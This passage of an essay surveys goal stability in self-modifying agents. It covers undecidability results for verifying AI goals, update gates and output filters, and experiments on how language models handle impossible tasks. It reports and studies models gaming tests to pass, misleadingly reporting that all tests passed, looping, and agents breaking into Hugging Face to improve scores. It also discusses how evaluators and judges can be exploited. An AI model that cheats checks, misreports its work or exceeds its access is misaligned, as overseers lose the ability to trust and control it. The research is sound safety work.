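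One reason for this choice is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent would refuse. Before the toss, that agent would have a reason to rewrite itself as one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it doesn't need the rewrite.

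In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's utility depends on its behaviour and not on how it produces that behaviour. Any policy that includes a self-rewrite is then no better than one that produces the same behaviour without a rewrite, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance doesn't have to trust a later self.

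A more realistic agent makes one choice at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other self will choose green, it will choose red. Such an agent could gain from being rewritten to choose green.

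Demski and colleagues proved that an agent making one choice at a time never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if five assumptions hold:

- Each rewrite changes only one other choice and cannot force further rewrites.
- Forcing a choice by a rewrite is worth exactly as much as making that choice without one.
- The agent does not face coordination problems like the one with the buttons.
- The agent knows that its later self will use the same decision rule.
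- The agent expects its later self's best choice to be worth at least as much as the best choice really is, by its present estimates.

The argument depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose the best choice tomorrow is worth 10 points. If today's agent expects its later self to get 10 points, it cannot gain by forcing any particular choice. If it expects its later self to get only 8, it will prefer a rewrite that forces a choice worth 9.

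The agent has to know how good its later self's choice will be, even if it doesn't know what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They regard the assumption as rather strong, and call their results mathematical sketches. They expect some limits on rewrites to remain even in better theorems, because an agent would never finish observing the consequences of a permanent change to itself, and so can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

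*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the last assumption by allowing the agent to underestimate its later choices by a limited amount. If the error is at most 2 points, the agent never prefers a rewrite by more than 2 points. The incentive to rewrite disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for every choice a rewrite could change.

Logical inductors may eventually provide the missing account of an agent that is unsure about its own calculations. But Demski and colleagues say that logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. An inductor's early credences can be almost arbitrary, so an agent that acted on the commitments it would have made at the start might be bound by bad commitments.

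Designers could also avoid much of the difficulty by keeping part of the agent fixed. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling agents, would be more excited about research that assumed a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm, because the rest of the AI could still become very powerful. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that a program attach a proof to every change it makes to itself. A fixed checker that examines each proof before the change takes effect doesn't have to trust proofs it hasn't seen. The Löbian obstacle returns if the program tries to replace the checker and must prove that everything the new one accepts is true.

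## Whether anyone can check that a goal will persist

Suppose an agent runs a steelworks. Each night it tests one more even number, and if it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it will switch permanently to making paperclips. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the agent will make steel forever, but proving that it will would also prove the conjecture.

An agent may keep its goal even if no one can verify that it will, because verification depends on what the verifier can prove. The agent itself may have good reasons to keep its goal and still be unable to prove that its successors will. An outside inspector, such as a designer or a regulator, seems better placed to prove this, because the inspector can read the agent's code, use stronger axioms than the agent's and run a larger computer.

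### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends Turing's result about stopping to almost anything else a program might do. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single program can determine, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as being shorter than 1,000 lines, which are easy to check. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, call Rice's theorem an ideal tool for finding the limits of deduction in AI.

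By Rice's theorem, no test can correctly decide for every agent whether it will ever depart from goal G. A variant of the steelworks agent shows why. It runs an arbitrary program p in place of the Goldbach search. The agent makes steel, runs p for a few more steps each night, and switches to paperclips if p stops. It departs from its goal exactly when p stops, so a test that was right about every such agent would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The same construction works if "departing" means overwriting a stored utility function.

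If a program could simulate the steelworks, an inspector who ran it for long enough would catch any departure from the goal. But if the agent never departs from it, the inspector may be unable to prove that. For example, suppose p is the 215-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory. If ZFC is consistent, the agent will make steel forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it will.

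### A gate for updates

If the current version of an agent is satisfactory, an inspector might only need to check each proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a program called a gate, which decides whether a candidate q should replace the current agent p. In practice, the gate could be a set of tests or an automated reviewer. It must always reach a decision, and ideally it would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

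Moser and colleagues proved that no such gate exists, even for a very simple kind of improvement. In their example, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current agent p scores 0. On input 0, the candidate q does the following:

- It runs the gate on p and q.
- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1.

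If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has turned down a real improvement. The gate is wrong either way. (The candidate has to contain a reference to its own text, which a theorem of Stephen Kleene's allows any program to do.)

The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others. One such score gives 1 to agents that never depart from G and 0 to the rest. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result comes close to restating Rice's theorem. They add an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They compare this candidate to AI systems that learn to exploit their evaluators.

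Returning just one improvement from a list of proposals, whenever the list contains any, is easier than judging every candidate, but no program can always do that either. For any such program, which we can call the searcher, the first proposal could be a program that outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 if not, and all the others could be copies of p. The first proposal is then a failure if the searcher chooses it and the only improvement on the list if it doesn't.

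Letting the gate toss coins does not help either. If a gate gave the right verdict at least two thirds of the time for every pair of programs, another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and adopt the majority verdict. That second program would be a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.

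An inspector who only wants the goal to persist can accept a gate that rejects some good updates. A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. A more useful gate accepts only updates that come with a proof, as the Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, this gate never accepts a bad update either, although Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many good ones. Their theorem rules out only a gate that accepts every good update and rejects every bad one.

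The theorem also doesn't rule out programs that improve themselves. A program that writes out every possible program in order of length will eventually write any improvement there is, though the difficulty is in recognising it. In *When Is A Minion Not A Minion?*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2015) suspected, by analogy with the halting problem, that programs cannot improve themselves. He thought there might be an undiscovered measure of complexity by which no program can write one better than itself, but admitted that his argument was far from conclusive.

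### Tests with a time limit

Moser and colleagues also show how to make the gate reliable by limiting what it has to check. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The gate can therefore run them all and choose the first that scores higher than the current agent. If each program gets a million steps and there are 100 proposals, scoring them and the current agent takes at most 101 million steps. The troublesome candidate no longer works because it would have to run the entire search inside itself. That takes more steps than a program is allowed, so it scores 0.

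This guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each raise this score but lower the true score, which counts correct answers however long they take. In a version with ten tasks, the original agent gets every task right but is too slow to score any points under the time limit. Each update makes the agent fast enough to score on one more task but causes it to fail another.

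| Updates accepted | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly finds that each new version has a higher bounded score, and none of the candidates refers to the gate or tries to fool it. A steelworks could decline in the same way if the agent raised each month's output by skipping maintenance and an inspector checked only the output.

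The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, so that slow answers count again. They leave open how quickly the losses could grow if whatever proposes the updates adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### Certifying the next version

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. A fixed rule turns every program into its next version, and the question is whether a property such as safety survives the change. More exactly, the theorem asks whether the two versions match, meaning that both have the property or both lack it. It makes three assumptions:

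- What the next version computes depends only on what the present version computes.
- A program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and so does its next version.
- At least one program has the property but loses it in the next version.

Whether the versions match then depends only on what the present program computes. They match for the silent program but not for the program in the third assumption, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether they match.

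Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the present one is. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In the example, the property is giving an answer to every input. The rule for making the next version keeps a program's answer to the input 0 and deletes all the others, so the next version never has the property. Anyone who knows that the present version has it can correctly predict that the next one won't. The undecidable question is whether the present version has the property.

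Other rules do support the conclusion. Suppose every agent in a collection will make steel forever, and each displays the text of some program on a screen. One such rule changes each agent so that it runs its displayed program at night and switches to making paperclips if the program ever stops. The inspector knows that every current agent keeps its goal, but no general method can predict which of the changed agents will.

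The paper also makes a stronger claim, that only a system that has ceased to be general can have its safety certified to persist. Gumbau Mezquita means that the system must eventually stop changing what it computes. But a guarantee can hold even if the system never stops changing. Suppose version n of an agent spends n million steps trying to prove any mathematical statement a user submits, and prints only proofs that a fixed checker accepts. Later versions keep proving new statements, but reading the checker's code is enough to establish that no version will ever print an invalid proof.

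Gumbau Mezquita could object that this agent can change only in limited ways, whereas a general system can modify itself without restriction. But if a system counts as general only when nothing limits what it might become, the definition already rules out most of what a certificate could rely on. According to the paper, limiting an agent to a small set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but the agent loses some capacity for self-improvement.

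Rice's theorem states that every test fails on some program, but it doesn't follow that every test fails on the same program. Whether a particular agent will ever depart from its goal is a single question, so, like Goldbach's conjecture, it cannot be undecidable in Turing's sense. Whether anyone can prove the answer depends on the agent.

Other writers also conclude that a guarantee is impossible because no general method can provide one. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, cites a 2021 proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. Partly on this basis, Haider concludes that completely containing a superintelligent AI that improves itself is "fundamentally impossible". Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that theorems of this kind rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. But the theorems only rule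 out a method that works for every secure system, so they leave open a proof that a particular system is secure. Haider's advice to manage risks rather than seek perfect control may still be sensible, because such a proof can be very hard to obtain even when it is possible in principle.

However, even a single general agent's behaviour can be undecidable. If the agent runs any program a user types in, no algorithm can determine for every input whether it will ever reply. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive formal AI system will display undecidable behaviour. But some properties of an agent can be guaranteed even when others are undecidable. If a fixed check blocks every order for paperclips, an inspector can be sure that the agent will never place one, even if the inspector doesn't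 know which of its users' programs will stop.

Gumbau Mezquita also shows that any check based on a finite number of inputs can pass an agent that misbehaves on all the others. This seriously limits testing, but it doesn't apply to an inspector who proves things from the code. Gumbau Mezquita argues that if one AI supervises another, an adequate supervisor must be as general as the agent it supervises and so needs a supervisor of its own. That is too pessimistic if the agent has to supply proofs, because a program that checks proofs can be far simpler than one that finds them.

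### Building the guarantee in

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but think designers can avoid the problem. They propose that designers start with a finite set of parts proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Designers can build infinitely many different systems this way, all with that property. The designer of the steelworks agent could leave out the nightly test, and so wouldn't need to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

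Their main example is a filter, in which a program called a judge examines each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge is known to approve. The filter works with any model that always stops, even if nobody understands how the model works. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of calculations. In principle, an inspector could instead check such a network on every possible input, but even a 100-bit input has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values.

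An agent that runs a language model in a loop might never stop. The simplest solution is to cut it off after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest a utility function that subtracts a growing time penalty, which eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a cutoff, although they regard it as a guarantee that the system will halt. It gives the agent a reason to stop, as the proof-seeking agent had after 22 days, but a mistake in the agent's code could still keep it running.

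Requiring programs to stop reduces their generality somewhat. Suppose designers have a method that lists only programs that stop on every input and output a number. Someone could write a new program that takes a number n, runs the nth program on the list with n as its input, and adds 1 to the result. This program always stops, but its answer on input n differs from the nth program's, so it computes something that no program on the list does. So no such method can produce programs for everything that always-stopping programs can compute.

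In practice, a step limit may restrict an agent only a little. Melo and colleagues mention 2<sup>80</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>24</sup>, as a tractable limit. An agent with that limit can still do anything that another agent on the same machine could do in as many steps. It would have to abandon a search for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture that needed more steps, but few owners would want to pay for such a long search.

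The filter may have greater drawbacks, because it takes extra time and blocks good actions that the judge cannot recognise as good. With a strict enough judge, the agent would produce only its default output.

Melo and colleagues compare the halting requirement to mortality and think AI systems should eventually reach a final state. But for a goal to persist, it is enough that each decision ends in time. The steelworks agent could keep making decisions forever, with the judge checking every one.

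Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that an inspector can check one finite machine but that, by a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can certify a property across all finite machines. This is correct, but designers who build each system from verified parts don't need such an algorithm. If the agent can build successors, the designers must also ensure that it uses the same parts or cannot remove the filter.

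Writing the judge is the greater difficulty, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that examines each order separately could approve a thousand harmless orders that together equip a paperclip factory. The filter also controls only the agent's actions, not its goal. An agent that came to prefer paperclips would have a reason to look for outputs that the judge wrongly approves. An inspector might therefore be able to certify that the agent's actions will always pass the judge without being able to certify its goal.

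### When people trust the checker

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

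The current version of the paper replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describe these definitions better.

The argument is easy to adapt to the steelworks. Let A be a safe and trusted system that inspectors use to check whether agents will keep their goals. A new agent makes steel and, in the background, runs A to check whether the agent itself will make steel forever. If A answers "yes", the agent switches to paperclips. Otherwise it continues to make steel.

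If A answered "yes", the agent would switch and A would have made a false claim. If A answered "no", the agent would make steel forever, and A would again be wrong. Since A is safe, it gives neither answer, and the agent makes steel forever. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that the agent will keep its goal, but A can never confirm it. A therefore fails to solve a problem that humans can solve, so by the third definition it is not an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan's main example concerns whether a program always stops, and they extend the result to whether a program ever enters a state designated as harmful.

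A time limit does not remove this problem. For any number of steps T, there is a program that provably does not stop within T steps, and the length of the proof does not grow with T. A safe system must answer "don't know" about this program unless it runs for almost T steps itself. Letting the system give rough probabilities doesn't help either. If the system always stops, there is a program that provably stops at least 99 per cent of the time but on which the system must decline to answer, even if its probabilities are allowed to be off by up to 25 percentage points.

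The definition of AGI is very demanding, because a system fails it by missing a single contrived problem. People would fail a similar test. Suppose a mathematician called Alice replaces A, and the agent switches to paperclips if she ever declares that it will make steel forever. If Alice never makes a false claim, she cannot declare this, because doing so would make it false, although her colleagues can see that it is true. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. A second AI system that trusted A could also prove that the original agent will keep making steel.

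These theorems show that no checker can give a correct answer about every agent, but they do not imply that any particular agent's goal will change. The agent that A fails on, for example, makes steel forever.

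## What current AI systems do with problems they cannot solve

We cannot predict what a particular agent will do from any theorem about all possible agents, so this section describes how existing AI systems behave when they get a task they cannot finish. If Clark is right, a mind with a fixed top goal would work on such a task forever.

Language models are an imperfect test of this. They learn to continue text, and further training teaches them which continuations people approve of or which pass a test. Nothing in their programs states a final goal, so they aren't the kind of agent Clark's argument describes. The operator also usually decides when a model stops, by limiting its output, attempts or spending. If a model runs until it reaches the limit, nobody can tell whether it would eventually have stopped by itself.

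Experiments can still show whether stalls happen in practice and what causes them. Goldbach's conjecture may be unsolvable, but most of these experiments use tasks that are much more obviously so.

### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave models maths questions that lacked information needed to answer them. Fifty were formulas such as ln(a + b), with no values for a and b. Another 300 combined the story from one school problem with the question from another. The rest were word problems and competition problems with one necessary fact removed.

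The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. GPT-4o, which was also one of the chat models tested, judged whether each response identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for more information. These are some of the results for word problems with one number removed (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Model | Type | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Declined or asked |
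|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and most declined less often than GPT-4o. Given only the question "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek R1 wrote thousands of tokens before answering 2.

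The models often noted early in their reasoning which fact was missing, but then returned to the question, guessed what the user had meant, and kept going. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) calls this the detection-to-abstention gap. Turing's theorem limits an agent's ability to recognise a hopeless search, but these models often recognised one and continued anyway. They had a poor stopping rule, which training might fix.

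All the models in that study date from early 2025 or earlier, and researchers have since tried several remedies. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes the remedy named in its title, and *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) tests ways to stop a model's reasoning early on similar questions.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learns to answer "I don't know" for a partial reward between 0.2 and 0.8, indicated in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and declining earns 0.4, the model does best to decline whenever its chance of being right is below 40 per cent. This rule is similar to the thrifty agent's, and neither requires proof that the question cannot be answered. The trained model also declines some questions that have answers but are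 too hard for it. According to the paper, AbstentionBench, a standard test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, has no separate category for questions that are merely too hard.

### Repetitive loops

Some reasoning models get stuck in something like Clark's infinite loop, repeating the same passage over and over. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this using problems from an American high-school maths contest. They counted a response as looping if a passage of about 30 words appeared at least 20 times.

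Looping depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word. At this setting, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses, compared with 4 per cent for the larger model that had produced its training examples. The small model looped on 51 per cent of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13 per cent at the easiest.

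Every problem in the contest has an answer, so undecidability cannot be the cause of the looping. In one case, the researchers gave the larger model the small model's working from just before it began to loop, and the larger model made substantial progress.

Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to errors in learning, and show how one kind of loop can arise. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step 70 per cent of the time and go back to an earlier point 30 per cent of the time. If the model cannot tell the correct step from four others, it splits the 70 per cent equally among the five, giving each 14 per cent. Going back is now the most probable choice, so at temperature zero the model goes back every time. In another kind of loop, the model makes a mistake, reaches a contradiction, starts again and makes the same mistake.

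A higher temperature ends most loops, although the small models still write much more than they need to. This is a little like boredom as Clark imagined it, because chance gets the model out of the loop without any judgement that the loop is hopeless. The higher temperature does not change any goal. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that some problems may be hard enough to make any model loop, however large.

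Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, compiled 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. A small model trained on DeepSeek R1's output looped on 62 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5 per cent with reasoning switched on. Some loops repeated digits and others repeated whole statements. The statement loops often began when a model could neither find a solution nor stop. Of all the results in these experiments, this is the closest match to Clark's description.

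But these loops are much easier to detect than an endless search for a proof, such as the Goldbach search, because they repeat themselves. The reasoning starts to repeat before the wording does. Duan and colleagues distinguished looping from normal reasoning with over 99 per cent accuracy by examining the internal states of two models. They also built a monitor that warns when statements are about to repeat.

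### Programming tasks that nobody can complete

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made programming tasks impossible by changing the tests that check a solution. In one version, a test required a wrong result, such as 5 where the specification implied 4. In the other, two tests contradicted each other. No program could follow the specification and pass every test. A model could pass only by altering the tests or tailoring its code to them, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

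The instructions told the models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw. GPT-5 still cheated on 76 per cent of realistic tasks whose tests expected one wrong result, but on only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained ones. On realistic tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent.

These figures are less precise than they look. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reuses the benchmark but excludes 66 of the 348 realistic tasks with contradictory tests, because the altered test files were broken. Without those tasks, GPT-5's rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 67 per cent, depending on how many of them it passed.

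The models had to use a fixed number of turns, so they could explain the flaw but could not end the task. Zhong and colleagues then let them end it by asking for human help. On the realistic tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter wording in the instructions also reduced GPT-5's rate on short tasks with contradictory tests, from 92 to 1 per cent.

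Clark expected that an agent given an order it could not carry out would keep trying forever. Instead, these models often produced a result that passed for success, like the AI with the dopamine drip, which satisfied its goal in a way its programmers never intended. Two of the models usually gave up when the rules allowed it.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar test on newer models, using 20 small tasks of their own. Each task had four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. The instructions asked the model to follow the specification, but also said the work would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts:

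| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating reports that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. In 97 per cent of the attempts with cheating, the model's reasoning identified the conflict that made the task impossible. Many of these models told the user only that all the tests passed, which was true but misleading.

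Ozer and Nti then told all seven models to put the specification first, leave the faulty test failing and explain why. They added that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the models cheated in the next 280 attempts. The new instructions both settled which demand came first and allowed the model to fail, so the experiment cannot show which of these stopped the cheating.

*Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, or 20 per cent when instructed not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent, or 37.5 per cent with the instruction. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, the same kind of instruction seems to have backfired for Opus 4.6. It cheated on 24 per cent of those tasks without the instruction and 31.6 per cent with it.

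The contents page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no test of this kind, but its summary mentions a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Difficulty seems to affect cheating in opposite ways in different tests. In ImpossibleBench, where no task can be solved honestly, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on 20 coding tasks, more models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks. The results probably differ because difficulty in ImpossibleBench mostly affects how much work it takes to cheat, while on solvable tasks it also makes honest success less likely.

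Models do not always cheat on hard tasks, however. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models choose research experiments, found no cheating in the official submissions of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The paper attributes this partly to careful instructions and task design.

### Open problems with a fixed budget

A test from the research organisation Epoch AI closely resembles the order to settle Goldbach's conjecture. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) asked models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. Each answer had to be a formal proof in Lean, so a model could not pass by merely claiming success. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

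A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, one after 15 hours and the other after 16. Its attempts at the other 66 continued until the budget was spent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none of the problems.

The models had no option to give up, because the test continued until they succeeded or reached a limit. The test therefore shows that an outside limit prevents a stall, but not whether the models would have stopped by themselves.

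Some of these conjectures may be impossible to settle. Adamczewski and Bloom note that one could be independent of Lean's axioms. Three of the 68 concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless it depends on axioms beyond ZFC.

Running out of money is very weak evidence of this. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. A model may also find an argument but lack the money to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites another Erdős problem whose solution took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

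Spending more brought diminishing returns, as it did for the proof-seeking agent. The main run cost about $20,000 and settled two conjectures. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets, settled three more at over $65,000 each, bringing the total cost to more than $220,000. Epoch could decide whether another proof was worth that much without knowing which conjectures were provable.

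An accounting error suggests that GPT-6 Astra may have adjusted its work to its budget. Epoch did not yet know the model's prices, so it used those of a cheaper model. When GPT-6 Astra had spent $300, its budget display showed only about $160 spent and $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom say the model paced its work according to the display and might have behaved differently if it had known the true figure. They don't report an experiment that varied the budget to measure this, but such pacing would be rational under the theory of the value of computation.

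The test could not show whether a model would try to get more resources, as Minsky and Bostrom predicted, because the models had no network access. Ozer and Nti mention that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to improve their scores. This fits Minsky's prediction better than Clark's, although looking for a better score is much less extreme than taking over the world's computers.
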